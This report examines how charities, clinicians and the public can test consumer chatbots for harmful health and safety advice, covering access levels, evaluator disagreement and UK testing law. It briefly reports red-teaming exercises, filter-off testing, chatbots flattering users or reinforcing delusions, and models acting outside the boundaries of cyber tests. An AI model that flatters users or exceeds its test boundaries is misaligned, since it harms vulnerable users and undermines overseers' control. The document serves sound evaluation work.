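A security engineer could probably have spotted the first two, but the last two depend more on knowing how abusers behave. The clue about spyware comes from clinics where specialists help survivors with their devices. The warning about provoking the abuser qualifies the standard advice to change a compromised password at once. Similarly, the nurses' advice on pancreatic cancer contradicts ordinary advice about fat.

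The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on safety. Two researchers first marked a trial batch of 30 answers and agreed well on completeness and safety (kappas of 0.75 and 0.73). They rated all 30 answers completely accurate, but in the main test they found inaccuracies in 44% to 62% of answers, depending on the chatbot. Either the trial batch was unusual or the researchers became stricter.

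In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) took 2,797 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. They found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the chatbot answers they checked by hand, compared with 17.3% of web pages and 13.3% of Reddit threads. Prakash and colleagues rated between 54% and 74% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. Part of the gap is probably because the studies tested different sets of chatbots and Prakash and colleagues marked an answer unsafe if it lacked a necessary warning. Tabassum and colleagues' figures suggest that survivors who search the web instead of using a chatbot will meet nearly as much bad advice.

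Neither study shows that evaluators without this background would have missed the faults. In the study by Tabassum and colleagues, computer scientists and social workers both labelled forum posts while developing the categories of abuse, but the two teams labelled different posts, so their labels don't show whether the social workers noticed things that the computer scientists did not.

Knowing a field also doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI products. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends Ruth, a specialist chatbot. In the test by Prakash and colleagues, 62% of Ruth's answers contained inaccuracies, compared with 44% of GPT-4o's. The researchers marked only 43 of Ruth's answers, and they had told GPT-4o to put the survivor's safety first, which ordinary users may not do. Still, they found no sign that Ruth or Aimee, another specialist chatbot, was better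 than the general ones. Ruth and Aimee also answered two thirds of the questions whose answers could have helped an abuser.

### Clinicians as testers

*The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study led by Rachel Draelos in which 16 doctors rated four AI models' answers to 222 medical questions written to sound like patients' own. Claude did best, but the doctors rated 21.6% of its answers problematic and 5% unsafe. They rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe. Newer models may do better. No untrained group rated the same answers, so the study can't show whether doctors find faults that others miss.

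*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, and its results suggest what kind of fault might need a clinician to find it. One of the authors works at Tavistock Relationships, a British counselling charity. The researchers tested 125 combinations of model and settings in conversations with 200 simulated patients, most of them at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug and alcohol misuse. A conversation could last up to 20 turns, and the risk often emerged gradually.

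The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Most responded sensibly to what the patient had told them, but some asked few of the necessary questions. An untrained reader could easily find such a conversation kind and sensible because nothing in it is wrong, while a clinician is more likely to notice the missing questions. This is a guess, since only clinicians and an AI scorer marked the conversations.

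Interviews with AI specialists give some support to the idea that domain groups find faults that others miss. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of red-team prompts. They concluded that these practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook who is using the system and in what setting. The interviews show how testers think about risk, but not which faults they missed as a result.

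### Members of the public as testers

In a study led by the University of Glasgow, 17 people without AI expertise, including patient representatives, teachers and parents, audited two prediction tools. One estimates which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other, a prototype, analyses young children's speech to help specialists assess the children's bonds with their caregivers.

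University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that participants easily identified possible problems, including some that the developers did not seem to have considered. They found it much harder to say how to measure those problems, though step-by-step prompts and examples helped. They also wanted to record benefits, and asked for a third verdict besides pass and fail. A charity's members could probably also help choose which harms to test for, if someone else designed the measurements. But nobody checked how many of the participants' predictions of harm were right.

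Larger public exercises could have produced a proper comparison. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three that the non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run in 2024. The first was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled to attack three AI models. One task was to make a meal-planning system give harmful advice about food. The organisers had invited people from many professions, so they could have checked whether participants who knew about nutrition found different faults from those who knew about software, but the paper gives no breakdown by occupation.

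The organisers picked testers for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. This rewards skill at making a model misbehave. A dietitian who knows which advice would hurt a kidney patient may not have that skill. The third exercise, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. This required local knowledge, because a tester who can't read Thai, for instance, can't tell whether an answer in Thai is insulting.

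### When experts disagree

If experts can't agree on which answers are bad, a charity's results may depend mainly on which experts it asked. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of training, then had them rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, was between 0.09 and 0.30 on every scale. Researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on ADHD.

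The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot had been clear about its limits. One gave a high score only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers two out of five. Another was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a two to 96% of the answers that the second gave a four.

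Jafari and colleagues argue that more training would not have helped, because the psychiatrists held different but defensible views of good care, and that an average of their scores represents nobody's view. They are probably right about the views, but both psychiatrists would presumably have agreed on whether an answer contained the words "I am an AI". A rubric can record that as a yes or no, and the charity can then decide openly with its members how much it matters.

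The clinicians who marked K-Bench's conversations used a more detailed, 47-item rubric, and any two of them gave the same mark 89.4% of the time. This is raw agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' figures. The clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time on how serious a patient's risk of suicide was. A group that tests chatbots on suicide should expect its experts to disagree, even with a good rubric.

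Disagreement among doctors had different causes in HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier benchmark for health advice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 2.4% of the variation in the doctors' verdicts to the identity of the doctor, 15.8% to the criterion and the other 81.8% to the specific case. Doctors tended to agree about very good and very bad answers and to disagree about those in between. Gaps in information, such as missing context, multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

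This is more encouraging for a charity, because it suggests that swapping one competent doctor for another would not change the results much. The charity could also reduce disagreement by adding missing details to its test questions, although information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation. It should still leave some details out, because real callers do and the test needs to show whether the chatbot asks for them.

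### Marking answers against a group's own advice

A charity that has given the same advice for years may mark anything else as wrong. Prakash and colleagues looked for six kinds of safety warning, five of which matched guidance from one American organisation, the National Network to End Domestic Violence. This guidance may well be right, and the researchers' own work with survivors supported it. But their method would have penalised a chatbot that left out a warning for a good reason, and it could not have detected a mistake that the survivors' organisations and the chatbots shared.

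Prakash and colleagues asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate chatbot answers for how confident they would feel following the advice and how hard it would be to follow. Their ratings did not track the experts'. Survivors rated the answers that experts considered perfect no better than the others, though there were only 22 perfect answers. Of the four chatbots, Aimee got the highest average confidence rating from survivors, but the experts marked its answers unsafe most often. An evaluation based only on users' opinions could therefore have recommended it.

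But survivors noticed problems that marking for accuracy and completeness would miss. They complained 71 times that an answer was overwhelming, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth. One of Ruth's answers was 692 words long. The experts had consulted about three sources for each question and marked answers down for leaving out relevant information. A chatbot that followed all their corrections might have produced answers that even fewer people could use.

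Survivors also raised the fear of an abuser's retaliation 72 times. One said it would be hard to get a separate phone plan when a spouse pays the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument. The experts had identified the general danger of provoking an abuser, and this survivor added a specific reason why a step that looks reasonable might be impossible.

Even this survey could not show what people do after reading an answer, because participants only imagined how they would act on replies to other people's questions. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that reassurance can feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years. An expert reading the transcript will not see that delay, but helpline staff might learn of it if they asked callers what a chatbot had told them and what they did next.

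### Developers can hire the same experts

Some developers already pay for expertise on a scale that few charities could match. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries to build HealthBench, which uses 48,562 criteria to mark 5,000 conversations. OpenAI and its mental health experts also built MentalHealthBench, which covers subjects such as everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

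Outside organisations that specialise in AI can also test models on a large scale. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis, but sometimes still handle stories and role-play about suicide poorly. People who study how chatbots fail may be more likely than helpline counsellors to think of testing role-play. As developers fix the obvious failures, a charity that tests only for those will find fewer faults.

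Many developers do not use outside experts, though. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of AI practitioners in which 58% said they involved typical users and only 23% said they involved experts in the field of use. Outsiders mostly tried prototypes or tested how easy a product was to use, which gave them little chance to change its purpose or basic design. The survey covers AI practitioners in general, so the largest chatbot companies may do better.

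A developer's general benchmark also has little room for any one condition. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) screened all 5,000 HealthBench conversations and found that 610, or about 12%, concerned mental health. The team includes John Torous, who is also NAMI's partner. Pancreatic cancer presumably appears in far fewer, and a benchmark with a handful of questions about it could easily contain none about enzymes or dietary fat. The team published its selection for others to reuse. A charity could likewise select and publish the conversations about its own disease before writing new questions to fill the gaps.

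A developer that hires doctors gains their clinical knowledge, but not a charity's record of what patients ask and misunderstand. The developer could also learn this by paying the charity or by studying its own users' conversations, which far outnumber helpline calls. The charity's advantage would then mainly be that it can recognise which of those conversations went wrong and is free to say so.

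### The missing comparison

The evidence so far suggests that practitioners are best placed to find advice that is sound for most people but harmful to the people they serve, and answers that lack a necessary warning or question. People with direct experience seem better at spotting advice that they could not follow. There is little reason to expect a domain group to do better than other testers at finding errors of general fact or failures that depend on elaborate prompts.

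Researchers have hardly tested these differences directly. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier studies by who did the testing, listing nine that used experts in the relevant field and four that used expert red-teamers. Only one study is on both lists, and it may not have compared the two groups.

A charity and a university could compare helpline nurses with general software testers fairly cheaply by asking both groups to flag faults in the same few hundred chatbot answers, without naming the chatbots. A separate panel would then decide which of the flagged answers were really faulty, without knowing who had flagged them. Without this check, a group that flagged everything would appear to have found the most faults.

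Suppose the nurses find *a* real faults, the testers find *b*, and *m* of these are the same. The nurses have found *a* − *m* faults that the testers missed. If the two groups find faults independently of each other, the total number of faults, including those that both missed, is roughly

N = a × b / m

If the nurses find 40 faults and the testers find 30, with 20 in common, the nurses find 20 that the testers miss and the testers find 10 that the nurses miss. The total estimated from this overlap is 60, so both groups missed about 10. The true number would probably be higher, because some faults are obvious to both groups and others are hard for anyone to see. Adding a third group, made up of doctors with no connection to the charity, would show whether the nurses' contribution came from their work on the helpline or from medical training, which a developer could get by hiring clinicians.

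## What access evaluators get and what each kind reveals

A comparison of helpline nurses and software testers would need nothing from a developer, because anyone with an account can collect a chatbot's answers. Most outside assessments of leading AI systems rely on such public access, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Public access is enough to find out what a product tells patients, but a charity usually needs the company's help to find out how many patients have had a bad answer or which part of the product caused it.

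### Ordinary accounts and test accounts

An ordinary account gives a tester the deployed system, including its filters, search tools and standing instructions. A nurse can type in the low-fat question as a caller worded it and see roughly what the caller saw. The match isn't exact because some chatbots also draw on a user's earlier conversations. A fresh account removes that influence, which makes the test easier to repeat but less like a regular user's experience.

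The nurse can't see what the company has told the model to do, how many other people asked the same thing, or, often, exactly which version of the model replied. This access creates almost no risk to security or trade secrets, since the company already offers it to everyone. The charity would create a privacy risk if it pasted in real call notes, because that would give patients' details to the company.

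Testers can also set up accounts for a particular age or region. Scienceline describes a study of 29 chatbots' replies to someone at risk of suicide. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for a different country, an error that a tester living in that country would have missed.

The age given for a test account also affects what evaluators can learn. In *AI Mental Health Apps*, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, reports that the app Wysa played adult sexual games with testers' 13-year-old personas. An adult's account could not have shown whether the app protected children. But a company that estimates users' ages from their behaviour may treat a tester posing as a 13-year-old differently from a real one. Giving a false birth date may also break the product's terms.

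### The API and the consumer app

Through an API, a group can send thousands of questions automatically and choose the model and some of its settings. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. These can reveal a rare fault without thousands of tries. Suppose a charity asks for a one-word answer on whether people with pancreatic cancer should eat a low-fat diet, and "Yes" has a log-probability of −5.8. The chance of that answer is

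e^−5.8 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. By asking repeatedly, the charity would need about 1,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. The shortcut works only when a word or two decides the answer, and patients seldom ask for one-word replies. Companies also have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

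The main drawback of testing through the API is that patients don't use it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They had an AI model play users with delusions or conspiracy theories in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. They ran every scenario on GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once through ChatGPT's interface, where research assistants copied and pasted 560 turns. OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as the models behind ChatGPT.

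GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattering users or reinforcing their delusions, through the API as in the consumer product. In the consumer product it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the consumer product did somewhat worse than the API. A charity therefore can't treat API results as a worst case for what patients will get.

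These results come from only 14 conversations per combination, and the two assistants who graded them agreed only moderately, so the large gap for GPT-4o is more convincing than the small one for GPT-5.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with those of an earlier project from August that used the same 14 scenarios. In August, GPT-5 accessed through the API showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed, though the model name was the same. A charity that ran its test from August to October would have averaged results from two very different systems, and the average would not have described either one accurately.

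Developers accept part of this argument. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because customers are likely to use Codex rather than a stripped-down interface. It also asks that reports state the model, settings, tools and safeguards tested. Kirgis and colleagues similarly ask for automated access to chatbots that reproduces the consumer product as closely as possible.

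### Structured access and versions without filters

Evaluators usually need the developer's agreement for any access deeper than the public API. In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which outsiders use a model through an interface that the developer controls. This is a middle course between publishing the model, which lets anyone copy and alter it, and keeping it inside the company. Shevlane was mainly concerned with how companies could release models safely, and other researchers then applied the idea to outside evaluation. For example, an evaluator might be allowed to switch off a filter or run an analysis on the company's servers without receiving a copy of the model.

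Switching off a filter helps to locate a fault. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice about insulin in 10% of answers without the filter and 0.5% with it. The filter is stopping 95% of the dangerous answers, so patients depend on it heavily, and anyone who words a question in a way it doesn't recognise may face a rate closer to 10%. The charity would not learn this if it tested the model only with the filter on.

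The company's standing instructions could explain other faults. If a chatbot never asks whether a patient takes enzymes, it may be because the company told it to keep replies short, which would be much easier to correct than a gap in the model's knowledge. Even with access to the instructions and an unfiltered version of the model, the charity wouldn't know how often real patients encounter the fault.

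This access creates a security risk. A model with its filters off may help with cyberattacks as well as questions about diet, and an evaluator who leaks the instructions could help others get around them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted outside the intended boundaries of cyber tests run by two external partners, in setups that differed from its public products. A charity that tests dietary advice can avoid most of this danger if the developer restricts the unfiltered version to questions about the disease.

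### Usage data

Usage data could show what patients actually ask and how often, which a charity can't learn by testing. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let three outside research groups study its users' conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, but no outside researcher read any of them.

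The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, such as what kind of guidance a user wanted. Claude answered the questions for every conversation and grouped similar answers into clusters. The researchers received a description of each cluster and the number of conversations in it.

Anthropic could review the work for privacy problems, confidential information, content that could help with misuse, and inaccuracies, but could not block findings for being embarrassing. Before sharing the results, it removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of each group's clusters, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic also removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

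The tool protects privacy by dropping any cluster with too few conversations or users, which puts charities for rare diseases at a disadvantage. If one conversation in 100,000 were about diet and pancreatic cancer, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three, which the tool would presumably drop. Anthropic would have to screen about 50 million conversations to collect 500. It also plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. A charity would need Anthropic to pick out conversations about its disease first and then analyse only those.

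The charity would also have to word its questions carefully. If it asked what was wrong with each answer about diet, Claude would find something wrong even with the good ones, so Anthropic recommends always allowing "nothing notable" as a response. The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's users, and nobody could read those users' conversations to check.

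The pilot began in February, and when Anthropic reported on it in August, two of the three groups were still writing up their results. Anthropic found it slow and expensive. It had chosen groups it already knew and trusted, and most small charities don't have that relationship with the company. The pilot also left out business customers and API users, so it would have missed patients using a health app that another company built on Claude.

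### Internal documents, model weights and levels of access

A developer's internal documents could show whether it had tested the low-fat question before release, what it found and whether it decided to act. A charity can't get these records by testing the product. The documents may include trade secrets, security details and users' complaints, so sharing them poses risks to both the company and its customers.

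Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. With full access to them, specialists can examine the model's internal activity as it answers, or retrain it to see what it can do. This helps them find hidden dangerous abilities, but a nurse could do very little with the weights. The weights also contain no record of who used the product. The main risk is theft, since a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. Some developers publish their weights anyway, and a charity can examine those models without asking permission, though it would be testing the model, not the app its patients use.

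Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access in January 2026, combining access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where they think it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability |
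| AL3 | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a third part of access, and the longest assessments they describe last more than 20 working days. Two organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had less than a week. A charity that has to bring patients and nurses together to agree on a rubric could hardly start in that time.

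The levels are for evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons. Charnock and colleagues count testing only the product on sale as no access before release, and note that filters can hide what the model can do. A charity needs to test with the filters on, because they affect what its patients see. A specialist with AL3 access to a model without filters could learn less about the advice patients receive than a volunteer using the public product.

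### Transluce's mental health evaluation

Transluce combined several of these forms of access in the evaluation it published in August 2026. It simulated 157 users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of models that eight developers had released since May 2024. On average, each version had about 650 conversations, or about four with each user, and each conversation lasted about 20 messages.

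More than 30 clinical experts helped Transluce define the 14 behaviours it scored and check those definitions. They came from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, a charity that supports people by text message. Half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The others are less clear-cut, such as helping with a story that may be about the user's own suicide. Separate scores matter because one reply can be both good and harmful. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may urge a user to seek support and still supply the suicide story they asked for.

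Transluce could have done all of this through public APIs. But it needed the developers' help to make its simulated users more realistic, so OpenAI and Anthropic analysed users' chats over a set period and sent it anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, Axios reports. It also needed help to compare the APIs with the consumer apps, and both companies and Google DeepMind gave it privileged access for this.

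When tested through the API, recent models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. These are not rates for ordinary users. Transluce also found that, apart from banners showing where to get help, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the APIs.

That seems to conflict with the large difference Kirgis and colleagues found for GPT-4o. But by 2026 developers offered that generation of models only through the API, so Transluce couldn't test them the way most people had used them. If GPT-4o did behave better inside ChatGPT, the improvement users experienced was probably smaller than the one measured through the API. Together, the two results are a good reason to test a product while it is still available.

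Brundage and colleagues complain that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can influence what an evaluator tests and publishes. Transluce published a template of the agreements it signed with the three companies. Readers can see the standard terms, and another group could start its own negotiations from them, but the template doesn't show whether any company obtained changes.

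Transluce also published a disclosure under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in external evaluations. The disclosure covers conditions that could affect the evaluation's independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which kind of access a particular test needs. The standard's first author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, so Transluce was reporting against rules its own staff had helped write. The disclosure is still useful because readers can check specific statements about who had access to what.

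The clinical experts supplied knowledge of people in crisis, while Transluce dealt with the developers and ran the simulations. This arrangement suits a charity with no engineers, but the charity then depends on its partner's choice of tests and on a contract it didn't sign. It can regain some control by checking the results afterwards. Transluce released the transcripts, simulated users and rubrics, so a helpline could have its own counsellors mark a sample and compare their verdicts with the AI scorers'. Transluce also told Axios that it planned to publish its evaluation tools by the end of 2026 and might adapt the approach to topics such as eating disorders.

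### Registries run by professional bodies

Professional bodies can also get real-world data from their members' workplaces. The American College of Radiology, which represents radiologists in the United States, runs Assess-AI, a registry for AI tools that read medical scans. Participating hospitals and clinics send it the tools' results along with radiologists' findings and details such as the patient's age and the type of scanner. The College can then look for tools that do worse on certain patients or scanners, or that get worse after an update.

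The College doesn't need the developer to run a test or share usage data, although a hospital's contract with the developer could restrict what the hospital passes on. Unlike a helpline, a registry records how many times people used the tool, so the College can calculate how often problems occur instead of just collecting complaints. The registry doesn't show how the tool works internally, and it leaves out hospitals that don't take part, which may be the ones that monitor their tools least carefully. Patients' records are sensitive, so hospitals have to remove identifying details before sending them.

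Using radiologists' findings as the right answer can also make the tool look more accurate than it is, because the radiologist may have seen the tool's result first. Suppose 20 patients have a bleed in the brain and the tool finds 16 of them. The radiologists confirm those 16 but, partly because the tool has reassured them, find only one of the other four. The registry would record 17 bleeds, so the tool's detection rate would appear to be 94% (16 of 17) when it was really 80% (16 of 20). To correct for this, the College would need some radiologists to read a sample of scans without seeing the tool's result, or it could follow up patients to find out who had a bleed.

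Other professional bodies could copy the idea where members use AI at work and keep records, as doctors do when software drafts their notes. The idea is harder to apply to chatbots that patients consult at home. A charity could invite patients to donate their conversations, which would give it real questions and answers without the developer's help. But people who had a bad experience would probably be more likely to donate, so the charity couldn't calculate a failure rate from the donated conversations. It would also have to protect very personal records, some of which would mention relatives who had never agreed to share anything.

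### The developers' case for limiting access

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes three reasons for developers to use outside assessors. Assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, check its conclusions using different methods, or supply expertise and staff that it lacks. The Forum says assessments should provide "only the minimum information necessary", and that assessors should prove they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. It sees their work as a supplement to internal testing and says developers should choose the timing and depth.

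The case for secrecy is strong when a leak could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, and the Forum is mainly concerned with such risks. Its report excludes general tests of model performance, so it hardly applies to tests for wrong dietary advice. A company that held a charity to the same security standards would be asking it to guard secrets it doesn't need. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential, but they want independent auditors to choose their own criteria and to have access in proportion to what they are checking. They suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises.

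A charity would fit most easily into the Frontier Model Forum's third role, supplying expertise, but this is the least independent of the three because the charity would be helping to design tests for the developer's internal use. Reviewing the developer's methods might suit it better. A pancreatic cancer nurse could read the company's test questions and rubric in an afternoon and notice that neither mentions enzymes. The Forum says such reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design. The reviewer needs a few documents but no special access to the model.

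### The least a charity needs

For a sound test of a consumer chatbot, a charity can manage with the following:

- Fresh accounts on the free product, and on any paid version that many of its patients use.
- Accounts or volunteers in each country it serves, and of the right ages if it works with children.
- Permission to send enough questions, by hand or by script, without the company closing its accounts.
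- A way to tell when the product changes.

Companies don't always announce changes to their AI systems. A charity can partly make up for this by asking each of a few fixed control questions several times a day. If the answers suddenly change, it should report the results before and after that date separately. It should also keep the main test short. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so the charity should date its findings and repeat the test later.

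The API is useful but not essential. If a charity wants to use it for most of its questions, it should first collect answers to the same questions from the consumer product and compare the failure rates. For independent answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two is about

± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers. With 100 answers from each, and failure rates of 10% and 20%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points, so the charity could only just detect a difference that large. If it can't afford a bigger comparison, it should test the consumer product and accept a smaller number of answers.

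With this access, a charity can report that a named product gave dangerous advice in a certain share of answers to its questions on certain dates. To estimate how many patients that affects, it also needs to know how many conversations people have with the product on the subject. The company could supply that number without revealing anyone's conversation or any detail of how its model works. If people had 20,000 conversations a month about diet and pancreatic cancer, and 5% of the answers were dangerous, about 1,000 conversations a month would contain dangerous advice. The estimate would be reliable only if the charity's questions resembled the ones people really ask.

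## Legal permission and legal risk

A charity with an account can test a chatbot, but only within the company's terms of use. A nurse who types the low-fat question twenty times runs almost no legal risk. The risk grows if the charity sends thousands of questions by script, tries to get around a filter, or tests for material that is illegal to possess.

### How testing can break the rules

The terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account, are the most likely source of trouble. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have banned users from extracting the chatbot's output automatically and from bypassing its safety measures. The first ban would cover a benchmark run by script, and the second would cover a good deal of red teaming. A company seldom needs to sue because it can close the account. If that happened halfway through a ten-week test, the charity would have half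 its results and no easy way to get the rest.

Computer misuse laws punish people who get into a system without permission. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies even if they don't intend to do damage. The US Supreme Court narrowed the equivalent federal law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person entitled to look something up in a database does not commit this crime by doing so for a forbidden purpose. A tester in the US who only breaks a chatbot's terms is therefore unlikely to be committing this crime. Using someone else's login or opening a new account after a ban is riskier.

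American copyright law also forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered an exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. It recommended against one, mainly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans rather than copyright law. That was probably right, but it left the researchers with the same difficulties.

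A company can waive its own terms, but it can't permit anyone to commit a crime. This limit matters most to groups that want to know whether an AI model will produce sexual images of children.

### Why the UK created a testing defence

In the UK it is a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI. An organisation that checks whether a model can produce one therefore risks committing the offence it is trying to prevent. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk. Most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

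The obstacle also affects the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) describes it as one of only a few organisations in the world licensed to search for this material. Its analysts have experience that most AI testers could not legally acquire. But a tester who produced an illegal image, even inadvertently, could commit an offence (IWF, 2025). The charity acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. It acted on these images after someone had made and shared them, and the law gave it little scope to test the tools beforehand.

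### What the Crime and Policing Act provides

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to create a defence for authorised testers. In an earlier version of the bill, this provision covered only child sexual abuse material. In November 2025 the government widened it to include extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

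The Act defines the testing by its purpose. Testers may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or test whether people could use it for that. Before anyone can rely on the defence, several things have to happen:

1. The minister drafts regulations, and consults the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities about any parts that fall within their powers.
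2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
3. The minister authorises particular organisations and sets conditions.
4. An authorised organisation carries out its tests within those conditions.

The Act doesn't restrict authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities "like the Internet Watch Foundation" as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". A cancer charity would have no reason to apply. A charity that helps victims of faked intimate images might have one, but it would probably find it harder than the Internet Watch Foundation to show that it could handle illegal material safely.

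The regulations can allow the minister to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and to charge fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. They can also make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. An organisation that acted outside its authorisation would presumably lose the defence as well, and could face prosecution for the original offence. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Hanson's promise of "strict mandatory operational safeguards". A group of specialists in AI and child safety is to help design them, so that illegal images don't leak, sensitive data is protected and researchers get support with distressing work.

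The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a committee report, explains that the government left so much to regulations because the conditions are likely to be technical and ministers want to be able to add or change testers quickly. The committee accepted this, but asked why ministers in London should hold the power for Scotland too. Both governments replied that separate systems could produce conflicting rules and delays. The committee noted that the two parliaments could achieve the same consistency with matching regulations. A charity that works across the UK would still find a single application simpler.

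### Whether anyone can use the defence yet

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but this only gave the minister the power to make regulations. The minister does not appear to have made any yet, so the defence probably protects nobody. A charity that began testing because it had heard about the new law would be taking a serious risk.

The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, with a prison sentence of up to five years. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the testing defence could let approved organisations possess these tools to find out what they can do. The offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

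This offence also has defences that do not depend on the minister's regulations. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, for instance, they cover people who act to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and anyone who assists the regulator Ofcom with its online safety work. A charity could argue that its testing helps to prevent crime, but it would have to prove this after prosecutors had charged it. Assisting Ofcom would be much safer, but the charity would still need protection for any images it produced, because these defences apply only to the offence concerning the tools.

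The testing defence has limits that regulations alone won't remove. Nearly all the offences it covers concern sexual material, so it would not help a group testing whether a chatbot gives out bomb-making instructions. It also doesn't require developers to cooperate, so a company could close an authorised charity's account for breaking its terms even though the charity had committed no crime.

### The objection that testing is optional

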